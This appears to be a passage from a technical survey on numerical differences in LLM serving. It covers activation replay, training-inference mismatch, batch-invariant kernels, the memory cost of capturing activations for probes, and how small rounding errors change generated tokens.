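Activations that match those in Hugging Face may still differ from those on a server that runs vLLM, which has its own model code and kernels. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a library that runs probes in either system and includes a test of whether the two give equivalent activations. For Llama-type models in vLLM, the library sums the two tensors that each layer returns, so that a probe receives the residual stream, as it would in Hugging Face.

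### Replaying saved text

A server generates an answer one token at a time, but a replay can process the prompt and the whole answer in one prefill. In exact arithmetic, both give the same activations. Attention in these models is causal, meaning that a token can use only itself and earlier tokens, so token t's vector after layer l is

hₜ⁽ˡ⁾ = Fₗ(h₁⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, …, hₜ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

where Fₗ stands for everything layer l does. Later tokens don't appear in the formula, so adding them can't change hₜ. If the vectors match before the first layer, they match after it, and so on through the stack. *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for checking the work of untrusted servers, uses this fact to reconstruct all the hidden states in one pass.

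On a real chip, decode and prefill can round differently. A decode pass has one new row per request, while a prefill may have thousands, so the software often uses different kernels for them. Some servers also store the KV cache at lower precision to save memory, in which case the original model used less precise keys and values than the replay does.

Saving text instead of token numbers can cause a larger error. A model might write "unable" as two tokens, "un" and "able", while the tokeniser encodes the same word as one. The replay would then have one fewer position, and its activations would differ from that word onward. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends passing the original token numbers to the second engine.

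Replay is fairly fast because prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as decode, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on verifying a server's answers. It also saves storage. *TOPLOC* (2025), a paper on another verification method, calculates that the final hidden activations of Llama-3.1-70B for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens would take up 6.7 terabytes. The token IDs needed to recompute them would need about 1.6 gigabytes at four bytes each.

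### How far apart two engines are on identical weights

The best measurements of how two copies differ come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its good answers. Many training systems generate the answers in a fast engine such as vLLM, then run the same tokens through a training engine to recompute their probabilities. This is a replay, but it is used to update the weights rather than to capture activations. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the differences between the two engines' probabilities to kernels, the order of additions and numerical precision.

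Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, compared vLLM with Hugging Face Transformers on identical bf16 weights. They estimated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

D = (1/N) Σₜ [log μ(aₜ) − log π(aₜ)]

Here aₜ is a token that vLLM sampled, μ and π are the probabilities that vLLM and Hugging Face assigned to it, and N is the number of tokens. They then repeated the Hugging Face pass with some of its rounding steps moved to the points where vLLM's fused kernels round.

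| Model | D by default | D with roundings aligned | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.00065 | 0.00049 | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.00074 | 0.00068 | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.00038 | 0.00033 | 12.5% |

These differences are small. By Pinsker's inequality, an average divergence of 0.00074 means that the probabilities the two engines give a token differ by at most about 1.9 percentage points on average. In each model, more than 70% of the divergence remained after the alignment, so other differences between the engines, such as their matrix-multiplication and attention kernels, probably matter more.

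The rotary embedding, together with query and key normalisation in models that use it, accounted for most of the reduction in all three models. Ke and colleagues also found that vLLM's fused code for Qwen3 keeps the normalised queries and keys in fp32 until after the rotation. This supports the explanation that capturing queries and keys changed Qwen3-0.6B's output by forcing an extra rounding there.

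Averages can hide large differences at individual tokens. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that, during training of Qwen3-1.7B, the log-probabilities of some tokens differed by nearly 1 between the training and inference engines, so one engine gave such a token almost 2.7 times the probability the other did. In a greedy answer from Qwen3-8B, the inference engine produced "The problem states that". After "states", the training engine gave 56% probability to a colon followed by a blank line, so it would have continued differently. Someone who replayed this answer in the training engine to find out why the model produced "that" would be studying a computation in which another token was more likely.

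Karvonen and colleagues measured how often a replay picks the token that was originally sampled. A typical engine samples by adding random noise to the logits and picking the token with the largest sum. If both engines use the same random seed, they add the same noise, so only differences in the logits can change the choice. More than 98% of tokens matched. A mismatch doesn't spread to later tokens because the replay always continues from the original text.

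Karvonen and colleagues also compared compressed activations. With only two output tokens, they could tell almost perfectly whether a server had reduced the model's weights to 4 bits. Ordinary differences between engines must therefore affect those activations much less than 4-bit weights do. This is more direct evidence about replayed activations than the reinforcement-learning results, which concern output probabilities.

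### Why small differences can ruin training

Ke and colleagues trained a model with each side running in either compiled or eager mode. Training was stable when both sides used the same mode and collapsed when they used different ones. Many replays pair a compiled server with an eager research library, which resembles the unstable arrangement.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* isolated the effect by building an inference engine that matched the training engine bit for bit. With vLLM, the training reward of Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. With the matching engine, it rose to 0.753.

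Replayed activations may still be useful despite such a collapse. Training feeds the mismatch into thousands of weight updates, where a small bias can build up, whereas a replay for analysis doesn't change the weights. But the experiments show that differences too small to matter in a single pass can matter when a system optimises against them. A developer who trains a model using a probe's score on replayed activations might face a similar problem.

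Using more precise numbers narrows the gap. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the two engines' probabilities agreed much more closely in fp16 than in bf16. The model's scores on mathematics tests were similar in both formats, so a benchmark wouldn't have revealed the mismatch. A researcher who controls both engines could use fp16 to reduce the mismatch, provided the model's activations fit within fp16's range.

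Developers can eliminate the gap and make replay exact, but only if they control the server's kernels as well as the research copy's. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) installed matching kernels in vLLM and in a training engine. For Qwen3-8B, the two then gave bitwise identical probabilities, even though vLLM split the model across four GPUs and the training engine didn't.

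### Replaying the choice of experts

Mixture-of-experts models need extra care. In each expert layer, a small router sends every token to one or a few of many MLPs, called experts. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks, and the token then passes through different weights.

*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) solves this by recording which experts the inference engine chose and making the training engine use them. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls this the most important MoE-specific change for stable reinforcement learning. An interpretability researcher could similarly save the expert choices along with the tokens and make the second copy use them. The choices would have to be captured on the live server, but they take up far less space than the activations. The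 second copy's activations would still differ by rounding, but they would come from the same experts.

### What replay gains and loses

Because a replay runs separately from the live system, researchers can use slow hooks or eager attention without affecting users. They can also run new probes on old conversations. Yu and colleagues built DMI-Lib for cases where a replay would come too late, such as stopping a harmful answer while the model is writing it. Replay can still screen answers before users see them if the server holds back the answers.

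Replay can also hide faults in the live system. If a server has a defective kernel, a second engine without the defect computes the activations the model should have had instead of the faulty ones that produced the answer. Comparing the log-probabilities the server saved with those from the replay could reveal the fault. It would also identify the tokens where the two computations disagree most, which are where the replayed activations explain what the model wrote least reliably.

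## Batch size, memory pressure and scheduling

Capture takes up GPU memory and transfer bandwidth that a server could otherwise use for requests. Even a copy that leaves every kernel intact can therefore change the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together, and this can change a request's result. Experiments without capture have measured the effect of batch size on outputs well, but the experiments on how capture affects batch size didn't check whether outputs changed.

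### Why the batch affects the result

An H100 has 114 or 132 processors, depending on the version, and a fast kernel keeps all of them busy. If the batch has many rows (one per token), each processor can add up the numbers in a whole row by itself. With only a few rows, that would leave most processors idle, so the kernel splits each row among several processors and combines their partial sums.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two processors and a row of four numbers. If there are no other rows, each processor adds two numbers, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). If there are three other rows, one processor adds the whole row in order, which gives ((a + b) + c) + d. The two orders can round differently, though real kernels usually add in fp32, which keeps the differences small.

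A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's result doesn't depend on how many other requests share its batch. In September 2025, Thinking Machines explained why the three main operations that compute sums usually lack this property, and how to fix each one.

RMSNorm adds up the squares of a vector's elements. The standard kernel gives each vector to one processor, but may split vectors across processors when there are fewer vectors than processors. Splitting changes the order of the additions, which can change the rounded result. The simplest fix is never to split vectors, but this makes small batches slower.

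Matrix multiplication kernels cut the output into tiles, often 128 × 128 numbers, and give each tile to a processor. An output of 1,024 × 1,024 has only 64 tiles, which would leave about half of an H100 idle. The kernel can then split the sum behind each number, a method called split-K. The GPU also has different instructions for different block sizes, and these may add in different orders. Thinking Machines multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and the results differed by up to 1,669. Each result was a sum of 4,096 products, some as large as a million because the inputs ranged from −1,000 to 1,000. Using one kernel configuration for every batch size removes the difference but reduces speed by about 20% compared with cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library.

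Attention sums over the earlier tokens in a request. During decode, each request has only one query, so kernels often split the keys and values among processors (split-KV). The number of splits usually depends on how much other work the GPU has, so the boundaries between splits can change with the batch. Fixing the size of each split instead of the number keeps the boundaries in the same places whatever the batch. With 1,000 keys, a kernel that makes four equal splits puts 250 keys in each, while a kernel with a fixed split size of 256 makes three splits of 256 and one of 232.

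Attention also depends on how the engine divides a single request. Suppose a kernel processes keys in blocks of 32 and handles cached and new keys separately. If a request has 80 keys in the KV cache and 48 new ones, the kernel needs three blocks for the cached keys and two for the new ones. If all 128 keys were new, it would need only four blocks and would group the additions differently.

Batch-invariant kernels alone don't guarantee the same result at every batch size, because the engine may switch between kernels as the batch changes. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists several choices that depend on the batch. FlashAttention-3 sets its number of splits and its tile width according to the batch. Mixture-of-experts layers use the settings tuned for the nearest batch size. When a model runs on several GPUs, the engine chooses how to combine their results based on the amount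 of data.

Switching kernels changes the result in some cases but not in others. For one type of attention head, Xin and colleagues found that two tile widths gave different values for 31 of 32 log-probabilities. But all 18 tuned configurations for the expert layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B produced bit-identical results to the one that SGLang, another serving engine, uses in its deterministic mode. They had to measure this because nothing in the source code distinguished the two cases.

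### One prompt, 1,000 greedy answers

Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B-A22B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, using greedy decoding and generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout.

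The forward pass of a language model typically contains no atomic adds, which are operations that add GPU threads' results in whatever order the threads finish. Its kernels either have enough rows to keep each sum on one processor or combine partial sums in a fixed order. Random thread order, which many people had blamed, is therefore usually not the cause. Thinking Machines also repeated one bf16 matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time.

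The forward pass is therefore deterministic for a given batch. It appears random to each user because the batch depends on other people's requests, which that user can't see or control.

Xin and colleagues measured the effect of load with SGLang's standard settings. They ran GSM8K's 1,319 test problems three times, with 8, 64, and all 1,319 requests at once. The text changed between runs for 790 problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B and 484 with Llama-3.1-70B. The final answer changed for only 33 and 16 problems, respectively, and each model's accuracy varied by about 0.3 percentage points. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that reasoning models are especially sensitive to such changes.

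### How much memory capture takes

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. Each layer stores keys and values for 8 heads, with 128 numbers per head. In bf16, one token therefore needs

hidden states: 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 262,144 bytes

KV cache: 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes

Keeping one token's hidden states on the GPU takes as much memory as the KV cache for two tokens. A 2 GB capture buffer holds the hidden states of about 7,600 tokens and displaces the KV cache of about 15,000. In the ShareGPT sample that Yu and colleagues used, a prompt and its answer average 760 tokens, so the buffer takes up the cache space of about 20 such exchanges.

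The buffer can be this small because DMI-Lib keeps emptying it. A program that held the hidden states until 64 such conversations had finished would need 12.7 GB. The Transformers library's built-in output does hold them until the whole batch finishes, and it ran out of memory at 64 prompts in one of Yu and colleagues' tests.

They also measured the largest batch of Qwen3-14B that fit on an 80 GB H100, with 250-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. DMI-Lib captured hidden states and logits with a 2 GB buffer.

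| Mode | Largest batch without capture | Largest batch with DMI-Lib |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 124 | 116 |
| Eager | 183 | 180 |

Two gigabytes would hold the KV caches of about ten of these requests, so the loss of eight in compiled mode is roughly what we would expect from the buffer's size. The choice between compiled and eager mode affected the batch size much more. When a researcher switches to eager mode to attach a hook, the switch may therefore change the batch size more than the hook's memory use does.

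Monitors with large weights, such as sparse autoencoders, take up more memory. A sparse autoencoder converts an activation into a much longer list of features, most of them zero, that researchers hope are easier to interpret. Blum and colleagues ran five sparse autoencoders with Llama-3.1-70B on four A100s. The autoencoders took up 11.5 GB per GPU, and the server could process about 35 requests at once. After ORIGAMI returned that memory to the KV cache, the cache grew from 20,000 to 30,000 blocks and the server could process about 50. Switching off the autoencoders' kernels raised the rate of completed requests by 12%, and returning their memory raised it by a further 20%.

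### When a smaller cache changes the batch

A smaller KV cache matters only if the server would otherwise fill it. On a lightly loaded server, the arrival rate of requests limits the batch size, and capture can even make the batch larger by slowing the model down. By Little's law, the average number of requests in progress equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time per request. If four requests arrive per second and each takes five seconds, 20 are in progress on average. If capture makes each request take 5% longer, the average rises to 21.

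A small change in batch size may have no effect. An engine that has recorded CUDA graphs for 16 and 24 tokens pads batches of 20 and 21 tokens to 24, so the matrix multiplications keep the same shape, though attention may still divide its work differently. A busy server's batch size also varies from pass to pass when nothing is reading the network's internals, so reading them only changes how often each size occurs.

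Neither Yu and colleagues nor Blum and colleagues tested whether the lost capacity changed any outputs. Yu and colleagues compared outputs across capture points but not across amounts of free memory, and Blum and colleagues don't describe a separate comparison in which monitors had reduced the batch size. The claim that a capture buffer can change a model's text by shrinking the batch is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one for a server running at capacity, given how often text changed with load in Xin and colleagues' experiment.

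### Eviction and recomputation

As answers get longer, their keys and values can fill the KV cache. The engine may then evict a request, discarding its cached keys and values and recomputing them later. This happens sooner when the cache has less memory. Switching on a large monitor while the server is running can also force evictions. When Blum and colleagues reactivated their sparse autoencoders, ORIGAMI evicted 15 requests. It starts with the newest requests because they have the least to recompute.

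Recomputation, like a replay of saved text, runs the prompt and the tokens generated so far through a prefill, which can round differently from the original decode passes. Xin and colleagues point out that the attention kernel groups a request's keys differently if it prefills 100 tokens and then decodes 50 than if it prefills all 150. The text the user has already received stays the same, but the new keys and values can differ slightly from the old ones and affect every later token. This is also an inference, since none of these experiments compared a request's output with and without eviction.

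Eviction can also cause carelessly written capture code to save two slightly different vectors for the same token, because the hook runs again during the recomputation.

Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem in CoRun, their modified version of vLLM. It starts a request only if the KV cache has room for the request's full configured length, so the engine never has to evict the request to make space. But this leaves some memory unused when answers are short.

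### Algorithms that depend on workspace memory

Some kernels need scratch memory, called workspace. For example, a split matrix multiplication must store its partial sums before combining them. cuBLAS and cuDNN (NVIDIA's library for convolutions and other neural-network operations) each offer several algorithms for the same task. Some algorithms need more workspace than others, so a limit on workspace can rule one out and change the order of additions.

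PyTorch's cuDNN code can take free memory into account when it selects a convolution algorithm, and it can try another algorithm if it fails to allocate workspace for the first. A large capture buffer leaves less free memory, so it could change which algorithm runs. This mainly affects models with convolutions, such as some image encoders, since most language models have none.

PyTorch normally reserves a fixed-size workspace for cuBLAS, so the amount of free memory should matter less. Users can set the size with the environment variable `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG`. In its 2025 post *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, lists the value `:4096:8` among the settings for a reproducible training run. This value provides eight buffers of 4,096 KiB each.

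cuBLAS results can also vary when a program runs several streams (queues of GPU work) at the same time, because the library may give them different workspaces. A probe that multiplies matrices in its own stream could thus affect the model's arithmetic even with plenty of free memory. Neither of the two capture studies tested for workspace effects.

### Slow transfers and missing records

By default, DMI-Lib delays the next pass when its ring buffer is full. A larger buffer only makes this happen later. New requests keep arriving during the wait, so the delayed pass may contain a different mix of requests than it would have without capture.

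If the user chooses to skip requests instead, the "drop-recent" option stops recording the newest ones first, so that older requests, which are likely to finish soon, have complete records. The missing records aren't a random sample, because prefill produces a lot of data at once and the buffer is most likely to fill up when long prompts arrive or the server is busy. The saved data would contain too few long prompts, too few requests from busy periods and too few early tokens. Every saved activation could still be correct, so checking individual records wouldn't reveal the bias.

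A researcher can reduce the bias by choosing requests at random before they run, at a rate the link can sustain. DMI-Lib's other option, "keep-by-pattern", gives priority to requests with identifiers chosen in advance. Keeping a list of the dropped requests would also let the researcher check whether they differ from the rest.

### Batch-invariant modes in vLLM and SGLang

Both vLLM and SGLang can make a request's output independent of the batch. Users turn this on in vLLM by setting the environment variable `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1`. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* (November 2026) still describes the feature as beta. The mode replaces attention and other operations with deterministic kernels, adds the results from several GPUs in a fixed order, and turns off some optimisations. It required an H100 or a newer NVIDIA chip in vLLM 0.16.0, but now also runs on the older A100 and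 on some AMD and Intel chips.

On recent NVIDIA chips, batch-invariant mode can also turn off torch.compile if vLLM has tuned matrix-multiplication settings for the model. This removes the compiler's fusions, including any that a capture point would split, so a capture point that is harmless in batch-invariant mode could still change the output in the default mode.

SGLang's `--enable-deterministic-inference` option, available since version 0.5.3, changes kernels and also controls how the engine divides long prompts into chunks. LMSYS gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts, with chunks of up to 8,192 tokens and attention splits of 2,048. Normally, the first chunk contains the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, which cuts the second prompt's second split after 144 tokens. In deterministic mode, the chunk ends after 2,048 tokens of the second prompt, so the second split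 stays whole.

The mode also makes random sampling repeatable by computing the random numbers from a seed for each request. In LMSYS's tests on Qwen3-8B, 50 trials of the same prompt produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. Xin and colleagues later found that outputs with seeded sampling still changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens.

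These modes are expensive:

| Mode | Source | Cost compared with normal mode |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' version of vLLM, 2025 | Thinking Machines | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 short answers |
| SGLang, September 2025 | LMSYS | 34% slower on average |
| vLLM 0.25.0 | Zhao and colleagues | Up to 74% less throughput |
| SGLang, 2026 development version | Xin and colleagues | 1.59 to 6.34 times the latency per token |
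| vLLM 0.26.0 | Xin and colleagues | 2.83 to 10.3 times the latency per token |

The overheads aren't directly comparable, because the models, hardware and workloads differ. Some of the largest latency ratios come from servers where requests arrived faster than the slower mode could process them, so the queue kept growing.

### Cheaper ways to fix the order of additions

Most kernels give the same result for a row wherever it sits in the batch, as long as the batch shape stays the same. CoRun relies on this to keep using the fast kernels. It prefills each request alone, pads every decode batch to the same size (256 in the experiments), and turns off split-KV during decode. In one test with 32 requests, a decode pass took 19.4 milliseconds in normal vLLM, 88.4 in batch-invariant mode and 32.6 with CoRun. The padding wastes computation when few requests are active. With a single request, CoRun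 was slower than batch-invariant mode once the padded size exceeded 64.

*BlockLock* (2026) also keeps the batch shape constant. In tests of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with batches of four, this increased vLLM's latency by 5.4% to 6.9%, whereas vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled it.

Detent uses fast kernels that are already batch-invariant and stops the engine from switching between them. It finds the few values that let the batch affect which kernel runs and replaces them with constants tuned for the expected workload. With this tuning, its median latency per token was 1.01 to 1.22 times that of the standard engines. Its accuracy on GSM8K was about the same as that of SGLang's deterministic mode.

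With any of these methods, a capture buffer that only reduces the number of active requests should no longer affect the answers, provided the operator keeps the settings the same with capture on and off. If a buffer leaves room for only 240 requests and the operator lowers CoRun's padded size from 256 to 240, the kernels may change. Retuning Detent after installing a monitor could have the same effect. To protect against eviction, a method must also produce the same result regardless of where prefill ends and decode begins. Detent's outputs stayed identical when Xin and colleagues varied how much of the prompt was already in the cache.

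Capture can still split a fused kernel or replace the attention kernel when inference is batch-invariant, and the model then gives the same altered answer in every batch.

### Verifying and repairing tokens with LLM-42

A single request that needs determinism can slow down the other requests in its batch. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 11 requests together in SGLang, which produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use slower, deterministic kernels, and the rate fell to 415. Their own method reached 911.

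LLM-42 generates tokens with the normal fast kernels and checks them afterwards. Suppose it checks four positions at a time:

1. Prefill produces the first answer token, T0, without mixing in other requests in a way that could change the result.
2. Normal decoding produces three provisional tokens, T1, T2 and T3.
3. A second pass of the same model takes T0 to T3 as input and predicts the token after each one. This pass always has the same shape, so it always adds in the same order.
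4. If the predictions agree with T1, T2 and T3, LLM-42 accepts them, along with the prediction for T4.
5. If only T1 agrees, LLM-42 accepts T1 and the second pass's version of T2. It discards the provisional T2 and T3 and continues from there.

The second pass also overwrites the keys and values from normal decoding. Even if the tokens agree, the new keys and values may differ slightly from the old ones, which could change a later token.

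Checking more tokens at a time makes each check more efficient, but a mismatch wastes more work. With Llama-3.1-8B, LLM-42 had to recompute 6.8% of tokens when it checked 32 at a time and 46% when it checked 256. It therefore checks short stretches from several requests together. More than half of the requests needed no recomputation.

The slowdown depends on how many requests need determinism. At 12 requests per second, median latency rose by 3% when 2% of requests needed it. Xin and colleagues adapted LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang and compared it with their own system, Detent. LLM-42's median latency was 15% to 20% higher when 2% of requests were deterministic, and about four to five times as high when all of them were. For long documents processed offline, LLM-42 was slightly faster than Detent when at most 20% of requests needed determinism. *MarginGate* (2026) runs checks only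 when the two leading logits are close enough for a small error to change the token.

Hooks on the decode pass may record activations for tokens that LLM-42 later discards. Even for accepted tokens, the recorded keys and values may differ from the ones that later tokens use. Recording the second pass instead would give activations that match the final KV cache, but they would be available only after the check. A monitor that has to react to every token as the model produces it would still have to read the provisional activations from the decode pass.

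## How a rounding difference turns into a different answer

Most rounding differences never change the generated text. A changed activation may round back to the same bf16 number at the next write to memory. If the difference reaches the logits, greedy decoding still picks the same token unless another token now has the highest logit. Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text, and the two outputs usually diverge further.

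Yu and colleagues didn't report how many tokens changed when they captured queries and keys, so the available counts come from other small disturbances, such as a different number format, batch size, number of GPUs or serving engine. A token changes under the same condition whatever the cause.

### When another token takes the lead

Let zᵢ be the logit of token i with capture off and zᵢ + dᵢ its logit with capture on. If token A has the highest logit with capture off, token B overtakes it when

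z_B + d_B > z_A + d_A

or, rearranged,

d_B − d_A > z_A − z_B

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) use this condition in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* to compare runs in bf16 and fp16. If no logit moves by more than e, the left side is at most 2e, and it reaches 2e when B rises by e and A falls by e. The top choice can therefore change only when its lead is at most 2e. If the lead is exactly 2e, the two tokens can tie, and the software's tie-breaking rule picks one.

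Suppose three tokens have logits of 20.0, 19.9 and 18.0, and no logit moves by more than 0.06. C trails A by 2, far more than 0.12, so it can't win. B trails by only 0.1, so it might:

| Change in A | Change in B | Change in C | New logits | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.06 | 20.06, 19.96, 18.06 | A |
| −0.06 | +0.02 | +0.06 | 19.94, 19.92, 18.06 | A |
| −0.06 | +0.06 | −0.06 | 19.94, 19.96, 17.94 | B |

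When the lead is below 2e, the answer may change but doesn't have to. The bound is also cautious because the logit that changes most usually belongs to a token that was never close to being chosen. Du and colleagues found a typical change of 0.026 per logit in TinyLlama-1.1B, a small open model, which implies a typical change of about 0.037 in the difference between two logits.

### How often the lead is that small

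TinyLlama answered 59 of 100 GSM8K problems differently in bf16 than in fp16. At the first differing token, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001, and in 30 of the 59 cases the two were exactly equal. In the 41 answers that stayed the same, the median gap at comparable positions was 5.9. The error accumulated in the layers was about the same size in both groups, so the size of the gap distinguished them.

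Du and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the logit difference arose in the last matrix multiplication, which one run did in bf16 and the other in fp16. A capture point in an earlier layer doesn't change the format of that multiplication, so it may change fewer tokens than switching formats does.

Exact ties are common because bf16 logits can take only widely spaced values, 0.125 apart between 16 and 32. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 models with 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies. The original models had an exact tie for first place at a median of 1.16% of greedy steps, or about 12 times in a 1,000-token answer. If either tied logit moves by one bf16 step, the model may choose a different token.

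Leaving exact ties aside, Felicio derives an approximation for small disturbances:

flip rate ≈ ρ × m / 2

Here m is the average size of the change in the lead, and ρ is the density of leads near zero. We divide by 2 because only about half of the changes shrink the lead. If 1% of tokens have a lead below 0.1, ρ is 0.1 per unit. An average change of 0.02 then flips about 0.1 × 0.02 / 2 = 0.001 of the tokens, or one in 1,000.

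### After the first changed token

If each token had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of changing, an answer of 1,000 tokens would stay the same 37% of the time. An answer of 10,000 tokens would stay the same about once in 22,000 tries. Long chains of reasoning are therefore very likely to change somewhere.

The changed token enters the KV cache, where every later token can attend to it. From then on, the two runs differ in their input as well as their rounding, so comparing their activations position by position no longer measures numerical error. Of TinyLlama's 59 changed answers, 24 also changed in length, one by 236 tokens with a limit of 256.

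Many changed answers still work as well as the originals. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical code in both formats for only 26.2% of problems, but both programs passed or both failed on 97.6%.

A bigger change to the batch doesn't necessarily have a bigger effect on the output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one Qwen3-8B prompt alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed prompts. Only the batch of 8 gave a different answer, starting at token 58, but one prompt is too few to show how often this happens. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) compared a batched and a sequential decoder that would give identical results in exact arithmetic. In bf16, they produced the same text in 20 of 32 cases.

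The same paper found an exception to the rule that identical runs give identical bits. On NVIDIA's GH200 chip, a rerun in the same process matched bitwise at only 30% of positions. The cause was an attention kernel in cuDNN, and switching it off made reruns identical. With the kernel on, two runs on that system could have differed even with capture off in both.

### Sampling at a non-zero temperature

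When software samples, it divides the logits by a temperature T, converts them to probabilities and draws a token. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". In one run, "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, and in a second run the two values are swapped. Greedy decoding picks a different word in the second run, while under sampling the chance of "eggs" falls by only 0.001.

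Total variation measures this kind of change. For probabilities pᵢ in one run and qᵢ in the other,

TV = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

which is 0.001 in the recipe example. If the software matches the two runs' random draws as closely as possible, they choose the same token with probability 1 − TV. Total variation also gives a good estimate of how many greedy choices change. Across Felicio's 802 copies, the median ratio of the flip rate to total variation was 1.05. Most of those copies were compressed models, which differ from the originals by much more than a few roundings.

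If two runs sample by adding the same seeded noise to each zᵢ/T, the margin condition applies to the sums, so the token can change only if the largest sum exceeds the second largest by at most 2e/T. With different seeds, the answers usually differ even when the logits are identical, so a tester has to compare probabilities or averages over many samples. Joshi and colleagues argue that a stable distribution of outputs is usually a better goal than identical bits.

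### Yuan and colleagues' twelve configurations

The best-known measurements of how far answers can spread come from a June 2025 paper by Yuan, Li and colleagues, *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, later retitled *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They ran four models in vLLM with greedy decoding, without reading the models' internals. Two were reasoning models, which could write up to 32,768 tokens, and two were ordinary chat models with a limit of 2,048. They tested each model in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They repeated all 12 in bf16, fp16 and fp32.

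The table gives results for AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The accuracy columns show the standard deviation across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. The length columns show the average standard deviation in the length of answers to the same problem, in tokens.

| Model | Accuracy, bf16 | Accuracy, fp16 | Accuracy, fp32 | Length, bf16 | Length, fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
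| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 0 |

The "up to 9% variation in accuracy" in the paper's abstract is the standard deviation in the first row, so the full range is wider. On A100s alone, that model solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 problems in bf16, depending on the batch size and the number of GPUs. In fp32 it always solved 13.

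Accuracy varied much less on larger benchmarks. In bf16, its standard deviation was 0.8 to 1.6 points on MATH500, which has 500 problems, and 0.4 to 2.3 points on three sets of programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The text itself was far less stable. Across the 12 configurations in bf16, 78% to 100% of MATH500 problems, depending on the model, received more than one answer, compared with 2% to 9% in fp32.

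In one of the divergences, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one configuration, but under another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. In the first configuration, the logit for "know" was ahead by ln(49.75/43.91) ≈ 0.125, which is exactly one bf16 step for logits between 16 and 32. In the second, the two logits were practically equal. A single rounding step could therefore account for the change.

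Yuan and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged over several answers per problem. The Qwen-based reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24 then varied by 1.7 points in bf16 with 16 answers per problem and by 0.4 with 64. In fp32, it varied by 1.2 and 0.7 points, so higher precision didn't consistently help. Chance alone could explain a spread of this size, because 480 independent answers at 54% accuracy would have a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points.

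The paper's remedy, LayerCast, stores the weights in bf16 but converts each one to fp32 just before using it, so all the arithmetic runs in fp32. It needs 34% less memory than full fp32. With LayerCast, the Qwen-based reasoning model solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems in every configuration tested on A100s. LayerCast should also protect against the rounding that a capture point can cause, provided the captured values stay in fp32, but nobody appears to have tested this. For evaluations, the paper recommends sampling several answers per problem and reporting error bars if there is enough computing power, and using fp32 for a single greedy run.

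### Larger models

Yuan and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, which shares some of their authors, extends the test to Qwen3-32B. With fixed random seeds, nine combinations of batch size and number of GPUs gave nine different outputs on AIME'24. For Qwen3-8B, changing only the number of GPUs changed accuracy there by more than 4%. When several GPUs share a matrix multiplication, each can add up part of the same sum, so the number of GPUs determines how the software groups the additions.

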